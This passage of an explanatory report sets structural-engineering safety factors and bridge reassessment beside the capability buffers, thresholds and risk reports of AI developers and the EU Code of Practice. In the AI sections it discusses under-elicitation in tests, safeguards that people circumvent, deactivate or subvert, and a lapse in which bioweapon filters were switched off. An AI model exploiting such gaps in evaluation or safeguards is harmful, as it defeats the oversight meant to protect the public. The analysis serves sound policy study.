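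Rare mistakes can cause most failures, as the beam from the first section shows. To reach a β of 3.8, or about 1 failure in 14,000, it needed an average strength of 229 against an average load of 100. Suppose that in 1 beam out of 1,000 a mistake on site halves the strength. Such a beam has a 30% chance of failing. The overall probability of failure rises to 1 in 2,700, and mistakes account for 80% of the failures.

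| Measure | Overall probability of failure, about one in |
|---|---|
| None | 2,700 |
| Make every beam 10% stronger | 5,400 |
| Find and correct nine mistakes in ten | 9,800 |

The extra strength makes failure from ordinary variation almost eight times less likely, but a beam missing half its strength is still dangerous. Inspection reduces the chance of failure more in this case and uses no extra material. Extra strength would be the better choice if the mistakes were smaller, because a modest reserve could make up for them.

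### Failures that nobody listed

Each partial factor covers a defined uncertainty, such as the chance that a material is weak or that a strength formula is wrong. According to BSI's edition of EN 1990, the designer applies the factors when checking for loss of balance, failure of the structure, failure of the ground, and fatigue.

In the National Bureau of Standards report, the first step in limit states design is to identify all the ways a structure might fail. The code committee has already done this for normal buildings, but the designer of an unusual structure may have to do it again. If either overlooks a type of failure, that type will have no limit state, β or factor.

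Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that an error band reflects only what the analysis includes, so anything left out does not widen it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. The engineers' model gave too little weight to how the seals behaved at temperatures outside the range of earlier data, so more precise calculations with that model would not have helped.

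The 2014 American shear formula had a similar fault. Its error statistics came from small beams, so they did not reflect the size effect that weakened the 4-metre Toronto slab.

A generous safety factor offers some protection against the unexpected. A column designed for more load than it will carry is also more likely to survive a collision. But this protection is haphazard. A larger factor on snow load, for example, does not prevent a roof collapse caused by corroded bolts.

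### Checking, quality control and robustness

Codes deal with mistakes mainly through people and procedures. A second engineer checks the calculations, inspectors compare the reinforcement with the drawings before the concrete is poured, and laboratories test samples of the materials. The annex on quality in the 2023 edition of EN 1990 is part of this effort.

Codes rely on robustness for failures that these checks miss. Robustness is a structure's ability to sustain local damage without disproportionate collapse. UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990* lists it as a requirement alongside safety, serviceability and durability. European practice is still developing, and JRC's *Just published* (2024) announces a report with new proposals for robustness rules.

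One method is to imagine that a column has gone and check whether the rest of the building can stand without it. The designer does not need to know whether a lorry, a gas explosion or a drafting error removed it. EN 1990 already has a load combination for the situation after an accident, which uses reduced loads because the damaged building only has to stand until people can leave and repairs begin. For an office with a permanent load of 100 and a live load of 60, the ordinary rule requires a strength of

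1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 60 = 225

and the rule for the damaged building requires

1.0 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 130

A gap in knowledge that affects several members at once can weaken this defence too. Suppose a floor falls only if two beams both fail, and each beam has the failure probability of 0.000109 from the earlier example. If the two failures are independent, the floor has about 1 chance in 84 million of falling. If both beams are designed using the same doubtful rule, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, because a mistake in the rule would weaken both. A backup that works differently, such as a floor slab that can hang from its reinforcement like a net, is less likely to be affected by the same mistake.

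## Reassessing an existing bridge with new data

The designer of a bridge has to allow for the whole range of concrete that a builder might supply. Once the bridge is built, engineers can drill out cores and crush them to measure the actual strength of its concrete. This is often needed because traffic has grown heavier and many old bridges fail a check under today's code. The owner of such a bridge can restrict traffic, strengthen the bridge, or use tests and analysis to show that it is strong enough. According to *Challenges Related to Probabilistic Decision Analysis for Bridge Testing and Reclassification*, the first two options usually cost much more than the third.

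### Why an old bridge can fail the check and still be safe enough

A code's loads and partial factors have to suit every bridge designed to it, so they are too cautious for many individual bridges. *Safety Assessment of Existing Highway Bridges and Viaducts* (Maljaars, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2012) points out that the European traffic load applies to any layout of lanes and includes decades of expected traffic growth. A bridge with 15 years of use left does not need all of that allowance. The draft of EN 1990-2, the European standard for assessing existing structures, notes that structures that do not comply with current design standards are "not necessarily unsafe" (CEN, *Eurocode*, 2026).

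An old bridge has also carried traffic for decades, so it is unlikely to have the very low strengths that a designer must allow for in a new bridge.

The third reason is cost. Adding a few reinforcing bars to a new bridge costs little, whereas strengthening an old one may mean closing lanes and working above traffic. O'Brien, Žnidarič and colleagues make this contrast between design and assessment in *Procedures for the assessment of highway structures*. A cautious rule that wastes a little steel in a new design can cause a sound existing bridge to fail its assessment.

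### Combining a prior estimate with four core tests

Engineers can use Bayes' rule to update a probability with new evidence. They start with a prior distribution for an unknown quantity, such as the average strength of a bridge's concrete. They multiply the prior probability of each possible average by the probability of the test results if that average were correct, then scale the products to add up to 1. This gives the updated distribution.

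Suppose that records of similar bridges suggest an average strength of 30 MPa, and that the engineer's uncertainty about this average has a standard deviation of 5. Four cores average 34 MPa, and individual cores scatter with a standard deviation of 4. The average of four independent cores therefore has a standard deviation of 4/√4, or 2. If the distributions are normal, Bayes' rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

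updated mean = (30/5² + 34/2²) / (1/5² + 1/2²) = 33.4

updated standard deviation = 1 / √(1/5² + 1/2²) = 1.9

The cores receive 86% of the weight. The prior counts for about as much as two-thirds of a core.

The 1.9 MPa is the uncertainty about the bridge's average strength. The strength also varies from place to place within the bridge, still with a standard deviation of 4. If failure depends on the concrete at one critical point, the engineer has to include both:

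before the tests, √(5² + 4²) = 6.4

after the tests, √(1.9² + 4²) = 4.4

More cores would shrink the 1.9 towards zero but leave the 4 unchanged.

Suppose that the largest stress at the critical point over the bridge's remaining life averages 15 MPa, with a standard deviation of 3 MPa, and that strength and stress are both lognormal. Including the test data raises the calculated β from 2.4 to 3.4 and lowers the probability of failure from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 3,200. An engineer who mistook 1.9 for the total scatter would calculate a β of 4.0 and underestimate the probability of failure by a factor of about ten.

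With the usual Eurocode values of 3.8 for β and 0.8 for the sensitivity factor, the partial factor for concrete strength alone also falls, from 1.34 to 1.20. The characteristic strength rises from 20.7 to 26.7 MPa. Together, these changes raise the design strength by 44%.

### When the tests bring bad news

Cores can also show that a bridge is worse than the engineer expected. The table compares the first result with two others, all from four cores.

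| Core results (MPa) | Updated mean | Total standard deviation | β | Characteristic strength | Partial factor | Design strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 30.0 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 20.7 | 1.34 | 15.4 |
| Average 34, scatter 4 | 33.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 26.7 | 1.20 | 22.2 |
| Average 24, scatter 4 | 24.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 18.3 | 1.28 | 14.3 |
| Average 34, scatter 8 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 20.4 | 1.44 | 14.2 |

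In the last row, the average strength is higher than expected, but the concrete's strength varies so much that the partial factor rises to 1.44 and β is slightly lower than before the tests. With an average of 24, the factor falls a little, but it applies to a lower characteristic strength. If the engineer kept the old characteristic value of 20.7, the factor would have to rise to 1.45.

The example treats the standard deviation as known, although four cores give only a rough estimate of it. The procedure in EN 1990-2 updates both the standard deviation and the mean.

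### Survival as evidence

Bayes' rule also applies to past loads. Suppose a very heavy vehicle once crossed the bridge and caused a stress of 22 MPa at the critical point. The bridge survived, so the strength there must have been above 22 MPa. The engineer removes all lower strengths from the distribution and scales up the rest. Before the core tests, about 9% of the distribution lies below 22 MPa. Removing that part lowers the probability of failure from 1 in 120 to 1 in 550, which raises β from 2.4 to 2.9. A deliberate load test provides the same kind of evidence.

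Survival under ordinary traffic is weaker evidence because nobody knows how heavy the worst load was. If the engineer knows only that the bridge has survived a period as long as its remaining life, under the same distribution of loads, the probability of failure falls from 1 in 120 to about 1 in 135.

The heavy crossing would also add little after the core tests. The most likely failure would then occur at a strength of about 26 MPa, and having survived a stress of 22 MPa does not rule out that strength.

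A load that the bridge has carried sets a lower limit on its strength on the day of the crossing. If the concrete or steel has deteriorated since then, the limit on its strength today is lower. The table shows the effect in the example without cores.

| Strength lost since the heavy load | Failure probability ignoring survival, about one in | Failure probability with survival, about one in | Reduction |
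|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 550 | 4.7-fold |
| 10% | 46 | 140 | 3-fold |
| 20% | 19 | 39 | 2-fold |

Losing 20% of its strength raises a bridge's estimated probability of failure by more than its record of survival lowers it. An owner therefore cannot rely on that record without checking for corrosion and other damage.

### Standards for assessment

Feiri and colleagues name two earlier standards that help engineers adjust partial factors using inspections and material tests: the international ISO 13822:2010 and the European CEN/TS 17440:2020. Loebjinski, Li and colleagues write in *Modification of partial safety factors for a semi-probabilistic evaluation* (2022) that the European specification allows a qualitative assessment of past performance, a quantitative check, or both.

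EN 1990-2 has replaced that specification. LNEC, Portugal's civil engineering laboratory, lists the new standard's publication date as 18 March 2026. A draft amendment was open for public comment until 21 October, according to DIN's *Eurocode* (2026).

The 2024 draft recommends starting with a simple check and adding detail where needed. It makes partial factors the main method but also permits full probabilistic analysis. A qualitative assessment requires an inspection that finds no significant damage, an understanding of how the structure could fail, and a long enough record of good performance, including under extreme loads. Engineers must keep the fixed load factors unless their country's National Annex allows adjusted ones.

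BSI's *Eurocode. Basis of structural and geotechnical design* notes that EN 1990-2 contains no rules for particular materials. For concrete, fib Bulletin 80 offers two methods. The design value method calculates each partial factor from the variable's distribution, as in the core example. The adjusted partial factor method starts from the factor for new structures and corrects it for differences in the target or the scatter.

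When engineers apply the adjustment formula in Annex A of EN 1992-1-1:2023 to an existing bridge, they use data from the bridge's own cores in place of the assumed scatter of standard specimens and the allowance for weaker concrete in the structure. In the example, adding 5% for geometry and 5% for the strength formula raises the adjusted factor from 1.20 to 1.26, still well below the default of 1.5.

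Lang (2025), in *EN 1990-2 Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design*, applies the new standard to a concrete floor beam in a 1940s factory that is becoming a cultural centre. The beam must resist a bending moment of 223 kilonewton-metres (kNm). With a steel strength of 180 MPa from old records and the usual partial factor of 1.15, its calculated resistance is only 152 kNm. Four tensile tests gave an average steel strength of 307 MPa. Updating the calculation with these results gives a characteristic strength of 260 MPa and a factor of 1.08, which raises the calculated resistance to 233 kNm, so the beam passes.

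Most of the improvement came from the higher characteristic strength, but the lower partial factor was also needed, because a factor of 1.15 would have given a resistance of 219, just short of the requirement.

That makes the choice of scatter important. The owner wanted little damage to the building, so all four specimens came from a single bar. Their strengths differed by only 1 or 2%, which shows how uniform that bar is but not how much other bars vary. Lang therefore used a coefficient of variation of 8%. But if bars vary by 8%, one bar's strength is also an uncertain estimate of their average. Including that uncertainty raises the total to about 11% and lowers the resistance to 211 kNm. The calculation also leaves out variation in geometry and errors in the strength formula. Combining the usual 5% and 2.5% for these with the original 8% gives a resistance of 221 kNm. With either change,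 the beam would narrowly fail the check.

### Lower targets for existing structures

Annex C of CEN/TS 17440, which Loebjinski and colleagues quote, allows a lower target reliability for existing structures because making them safer costs relatively more. This is consistent with the cost model for choosing targets.

Maljaars and colleagues report targets and factors for important Dutch highway bridges where wind is not the main load. A bridge below the disapproval level is unsafe and should close to traffic. The repair level applies when an owner strengthens or extends a bridge.

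| | Period (years) | β for the period | β for one year | Factor on traffic | Factor on weight, Expression 6.10b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bridge | 100 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Repair level | 15 | 3.6 to 3.8 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Disapproval level | 15 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.25 | 1.10 |

If the bridge in the core example has 15 years left, its β of 3.4 is just high enough to keep it open under these rules. If the owner decided to strengthen it, β would have to reach at least 3.6.

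The shorter period also slightly reduces the traffic load itself. On a road with two million lorries a year, the Dutch formula gives a 15-year load only about 5% below the 100-year load, because the heaviest load in a period grows slowly as the period lengthens.

Like ISO 2394, the Dutch rules limit the annual risk to life, which is why they use a period of at least 15 years even for a bridge that will close sooner. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical framework for determining target reliability indices*, similarly combine costs and risk to life. They estimated how many people bridge failures kill from 241 collapses of small and medium-span bridges in China between 1983 and 2024. They then used cost optimization, the cost of saving a life, and limits on individual and group risk to recommend three levels of target reliability indices for whole bridges and for their components.

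A lower target can also change the material factor directly. Loebjinski and colleagues propose reducing the factor for existing timber in bending or compression from 1.3 to 1.20 where variable loads act.

### The Danish bridge programme

Denmark has used probabilistic assessment on real bridges for decades. The Danish Road Directorate published a formal guideline in 2004, according to Austroads' *Application of Probability Based Assessment to Bridges* (2017). *Guideline for Reliability-Based Classification of Existing Bridges* (Roldsgaard, O'Connor and Pedersen, 2023) presents an updated version, which reflects a commitment to consider the method for every bridge that fails the ordinary check. A bridge may miss individual requirements of the general code as long as it meets the overall level of safety.

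*Capacity Upgrade of Existing Bridges by Probabilistic Methods* (Roldsgaard, 2021) describes a four-span prestressed concrete motorway bridge. The first probabilistic calculation, for a vehicle of about 109 tonnes alongside one of about 53 tonnes, gave a β of 3.74, below the target of 4.75. Tests on concrete from the bridge then gave a characteristic strength of 61.5 MPa. The engineers cautiously used 50 MPa, which still raised the assumed average strength from 36.2 to 58.7 MPa.

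The bridge's load rating rose from Class 70 to Class 115. The guideline requires bridges to meet the target reliability, which implies a β of at least 4.75 at the new rating. The notional annual failure probability therefore fell from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in a million or less. The calculation also produced bridge-specific partial factors. For Class 100 traffic, the concrete factor fell from 1.45 to 1.30 and the steel factor from 1.20 to 1.12, but the factor on the heavier vehicle rose from 1.25 to 1.31.

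Roldsgaard lists cost savings without giving an amount. *Bridge owners benefits from probability-based management of old bridges* (Bjerrum and Enevoldsen, 2007) reports savings of more than €21.5 million across five projects, ranging from over €0.5 million to over €12.5 million per project. Bjerrum and Enevoldsen worked for the Road Directorate and its consultant Ramboll, so they had an interest in the programme's success. *Sustainable Upgrading of Existing Bridges by Reliability-Based Assessment* (Nielsen, Roldsgaard and Honfi, 2023) reports increases of up to 60% in permitted traffic load.

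Some of the improvement comes from using a different structural model rather than better statistics. On the Storstrøm Bridge, which opened in 1937, an ordinary check suggested that the deck slab could carry only 61% of the required load, while a probabilistic analysis gave a β of 7.20. The probabilistic analysis also used a new model, in which the slab can redistribute load after its steel yields. The value of 7.20 ignores the slab's serious deterioration, so the engineers calculated separately how β would fall as the damage grew.

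At Skovdiget, near Copenhagen, the owner updated the deterioration model. In 1998, engineers estimated that the damaged bridge would meet its safety requirement for another six years. In 2002, after further inspections, they revised the estimate to ten more years. The owner could plan to replace the bridge in 2010.

### Unrepresentative tests and convenient priors

Inspectors tend to drill where they can reach safely and where a hole will do little harm. The weakest concrete may be elsewhere, for example under a leaking joint above a pier. EN 1990-2 asks for samples from representative locations, but an owner may restrict the testing, as Lang's example shows.

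Drilling more cores in the same accessible places does not resolve the uncertainty about whether they represent the critical area. In the core example, suppose the difference in average strength between the two has a standard deviation of 3 MPa. The β from four cores then falls from 3.42 to 3.15, below the Dutch disapproval level. A hundred cores from the accessible places would raise it only to 3.25, so four cores from the critical area are more useful.

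An engineer under pressure to keep a bridge open could also choose a favourable prior. With the same four cores, a prior average of 38 MPa and a standard deviation of 2 MPa would raise β from 3.4 to 3.9. With almost no weight on any prior, the cores give 3.5. An assessor can guard against this by fixing the prior before the tests, taking it from records of comparable bridges, and reporting the result under several priors. If the bridge passes only with the most favourable prior, the owner needs more data.

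Stopping an assessment as soon as a bridge passes biases the results toward passing. Engineers examine bridges that fail the first check more closely, and so correct many results that were too pessimistic. A weak bridge that passes because its drawings are wrong may not be checked again. Testing some of the bridges that pass would show how often this happens.

### Unequal safety for users of old and new bridges

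The Dutch annual targets correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 10 million for a new bridge and 1 in 32,000 for an old one at the disapproval level. The notional risk of collapse is therefore about 300 times as high for the old bridge.

The risk to each driver is still very small. Someone who crosses twice a day for 20 seconds each time is on the bridge for about 0.05% of the year. If a collapse killed everyone on the bridge, this driver's annual risk would be about 1 in 70 million, or somewhat higher because collapse is more likely in heavy traffic. The money needed to bring every old bridge up to the standard for new ones could probably save more lives elsewhere on the roads.

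The inequality matters more across a whole network. A thousand bridges at the disapproval level would have about one collapse every 32 years, compared with one every 10,000 years if they met the level for new bridges. The Dutch rules reduce this risk gradually by requiring the higher repair level whenever an owner strengthens or extends a bridge.

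## Safety buffers in AI developers' policies and the European Code of Practice

The owner of an old bridge can test its concrete once and rely on the result for years, because sound concrete changes slowly. AI developers' test results go out of date much sooner. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and their policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A model may improve between tests, and a test may miss some of its abilities, so a developer needs a capability buffer, a margin between the ability it measures and the threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first set this buffer as a single number, much like the old factor of safety.

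### The sixfold buffer of 2023

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured progress in effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for improvements in training methods. It is roughly the compute that the same model would have needed without those improvements. If a developer triples the compute, and better methods get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute rises ninefold.

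Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and new tools. The tests were meant to give a warning when a model's effective compute was about a sixth of that needed to reach the dangerous level of ability.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 600, so the tests give a warning at 100. A model at 99 passes. The next test is due at 396, where the model fails but is still below 600. The interval between tests can therefore use up a factor of 4, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else.

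Anthropic intended that remainder to let training continue safely during testing, which could take some time. It also relied on the buffer when testing partly trained models, whose abilities are harder to judge. If a model already in use turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw the model.

A factor of 1.5 could easily be too small to cover improvements in elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out what a model can do. If better elicitation had the same effect as doubling effective compute, the model at 396 would perform like one at 792, well past the threshold. Anthropic tried to limit this error by testing with elicitation close to the best it had. It also foresaw that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer because elicitation keeps improving.

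The policy justifies the size of the buffer only by noting that 6 is larger than 4. It does not estimate the chance that a model would overshoot. The committees that chose the old factors of safety also relied on judgment, but they could look at thousands of buildings that had stood for decades, while Anthropic had no comparable record.

Other developers made similar choices. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold rise in effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version relies instead on alert thresholds, which are test results meant to show that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. The company can lower these thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. This is more flexible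 than a fixed multiple, but the framework does not specify the buffer's size.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024.

| Version of the policy | When an assessment is due | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | After a fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | No figure |
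| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Risk Report every three to six months | No figure |

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. The company had already had trouble applying the sixfold buffer. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

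Anthropic changed the interval from three months to six for a different reason, having found that the shorter interval led its teams to test more often but less well. A longer interval allows more growth between tests, while better tests have smaller errors, so the change increased one uncertainty and reduced another. To tell whether that was a good trade, a developer would need separate allowances for growth and test error instead of a single buffer.

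Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defines effective compute more exactly. Effective compute rises by a factor of K when a model improves on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. The company planned to measure this on subjects related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It tracked improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation by calendar time because it had no measure of their effect.

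Version 2.2 replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement that Anthropic show a model was "sufficiently below" each threshold, or else treat the model as if it had crossed it. The policy left some headroom in case someone stole a model or fine-tuned it in the months after testing, though Anthropic called these effects very difficult to estimate. It also called for informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before stronger safeguards were ready.

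This rule is safer than a number that nobody can verify, because doubt leads to more protection. But it leaves the meaning of "sufficiently" to the company's judgment, and two assessors with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions.

### Risk Reports in place of a fixed distance

By 2026 the tests had become hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

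Version 3.0 replaced the earlier scheme with Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and the safeguards in place. It also dropped the implied promise to pause whenever the company could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, but came to think it better than retaining a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

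Four revisions followed between April and July. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research, and version 3.4 also allowed a report to describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the latest published assessment can be seven months out of date. To limit this delay, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

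The faster progress is, the more growth a fixed number of months allows. Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress with effective compute that grows 81-fold a year instead of the normal ninefold. In six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate, so the old sixfold buffer would have been enough only at the normal rate. These figures are only an illustration, but AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

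### How outside reviewers judge the distance

Several of these reviews examine whether a model is as far from danger as its developer believes, though none scores a developer's buffer. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concludes in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim.

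METR was more favourable about the August report, but still disagreed with it about the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because a buffer is meant to give a warning while the risk is still low, though the warning is of little use if the developer recognises it only months later.

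Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares METR's findings with the wording of the policy and thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation. Outsiders will find the question hard to settle. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

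Williams and Freund point out an incentive that affects any buffer a developer measures for itself. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. An engineer whose client wants to keep a bridge open is under similar pressure, but the structural code fixes the target reliability and most of the safety factors in advance.

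A developer can also use a delay as a safety buffer. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A delay gives researchers time to strengthen safeguards, but it does not make the model less capable.

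### The safety margin in the European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the providers of the most advanced models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply. Under Measure 4.1 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider that signs defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

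The margin must take account of three sources of uncertainty. The table sets each beside its nearest equivalent in structural engineering.

| Source in Measure 4.1 | The code's examples | Nearest structural equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the source of risk | Capabilities that improve after the assessment | Traffic that grows heavier after a bridge opens |
| Weaknesses of the assessment | Under-elicitation; the past accuracy of similar assessments | Error in a strength formula |
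| Failure of safeguards | Safeguards that people circumvent, deactivate or subvert | Material weaker than specified |

This is closer to a set of partial factors than Anthropic's sixfold buffer was, because it separates uncertainties that developers would measure in different ways. But a structural code also specifies the size of each factor, a target reliability, and a rule for combining loads. Measure 4.1 contains none of these and requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

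There are reasonable arguments for not specifying the size of safety margins in the Code. Anthropic had tried a fixed number and could not show whether its tests met it, and a number in an official code would have been harder to withdraw. But without a specified size, two providers with the same evidence could choose very different margins and each call its own appropriate.

The lack of a target is a more basic problem, because without one nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough. Each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may express its estimates in words such as "moderate" instead of as probabilities. To use the method behind structural partial factors, a provider would first have to quantify both the uncertainties and the risk it was willing to accept.

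The combination rule matters because the three sources of error may not be independent. A new prompting technique could both reveal an ability that the tests missed and get past the safeguards. Adding the three allowances in full would cover this case but would be too cautious if the errors seldom occurred together.

Safeguards can also fail in ways that tests of their strength would not reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lapse lasted eleven months. An allowance based on how often attackers defeat a working filter would not cover a filter that is not running. For the same reason, structural codes treat gross errors separately and rely on checks and inspection to catch them.

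Other parts of the code could eventually supply some of the missing numbers. Providers must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date or an amount of training compute. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Before releasing a model, they must send the EU's AI Office a report describing the safety margin and the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. If the office compared these reports with what people later found the models could do, it could measure the bias and scatter of the assessments, as engineers do when they compare a strength formula with laboratory tests.

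### Proposals for common thresholds

The code lets each provider define its own tiers, so a given tier may not mean the same thing at two companies. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy proposes industry-wide thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI systems in sensitive positions, and automated research. At each threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would prefer independent bodies to decide which arguments are good enough, with governments harmonising their standards of evidence. It acknowledges that developers may otherwise disagree about what counts as a good assessment. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research.

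An older proposal, in IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, comes closer to a target reliability. The paper tentatively suggests defining safety levels by the yearly probability of harm, with each company's third level starting at one hundredth of the probability set for its fourth. A company that set its fourth level at 1 in 10,000 a year, for example, would start its third at 1 in a million. These probabilities describe a model before any safeguards, whereas a structural target applies to the finished building, so the two are not directly comparable. The proposal would give developers a common scale, but to place a model on it they would have to estimate how far its real abilities might exceed its test results.

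## Measurements of AI capability growth, elicitation gaps and scoring noise

To place a model on a common scale of danger, a developer has to estimate how much the model may improve before the next test, how much ability the test missed, and how much chance affected the score. A capability buffer needs an allowance for each. Code committees could size their safety factors from load surveys, decades of weather records and laboratory tests, while AI developers have a few years of benchmark scores, some comparisons of the same model under different conditions, and ordinary sampling statistics.

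### The growth trend

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150. Epoch measures growth by fitting a straight line through the models that had the highest score when they came out. For the 13 such models released between September 2024 and June 2026, the line rises 14 points a year. A developer that tests every six months should therefore expect about 7 points of growth between tests.

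Actual progress is less even than the trend, with the record rising by 4.8, 7.6 and 7.4 points in three successive half-years from December 2024. To show how far the next record might differ from the trend, Epoch refits the trend to 500 resampled sets of scores and adds the scatter of individual models. The trend value for 12 November 2026 is 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. This interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, or two and a half months of growth.

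*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that week. This is about five months ahead of the trend and at the very top of the interval. The record had risen by 11.5 points in the five months since June, while the trend implied a rise of 6. Changes to the index may explain part of the jump, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in the September data but 152 on a later Epoch AI page, *Claude Opus 4.5*.

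Uncertainty about the slope matters less than this scatter. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a rate of 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Over six months, that interval implies a gain of 6.5 to 9 points.

The top score among one company's public models can also rise by more at once than the industry-wide record does. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in May 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 twelve days later, a gain equal to four months of growth at the trend rate. Some of that gain had probably been made before it became public, because Anthropic had been sharing a restricted model, Mythos Preview, with selected organisations since April.

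The prediction interval also assumes that the trend will continue. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the record rose by only 6 points a year. By the end of February 2025, the old trend line had reached 135.6 and the new one 143.8, so a developer relying on the old line would have been about 8 points too low, equal to seven months of growth at the new rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a break in the trend in four measures of capability and found one in the index and some of the others. Another break is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

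### Growth in particular abilities

Capability thresholds concern particular dangerous abilities, which may grow faster than the general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies a similar method to about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

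If a developer's models are on trend at one test and seven months ahead of trend at the next, six months later, they have made thirteen months of ordinary progress in six months. Even at the lower end of the interval, they have made nine months of progress, so a buffer sized for six months of ordinary growth would be too small.

The evidence of capability growth is weaker for finding software flaws than for exploiting them. In 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing software came with up to $100 million of free model use, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a more expensive search.

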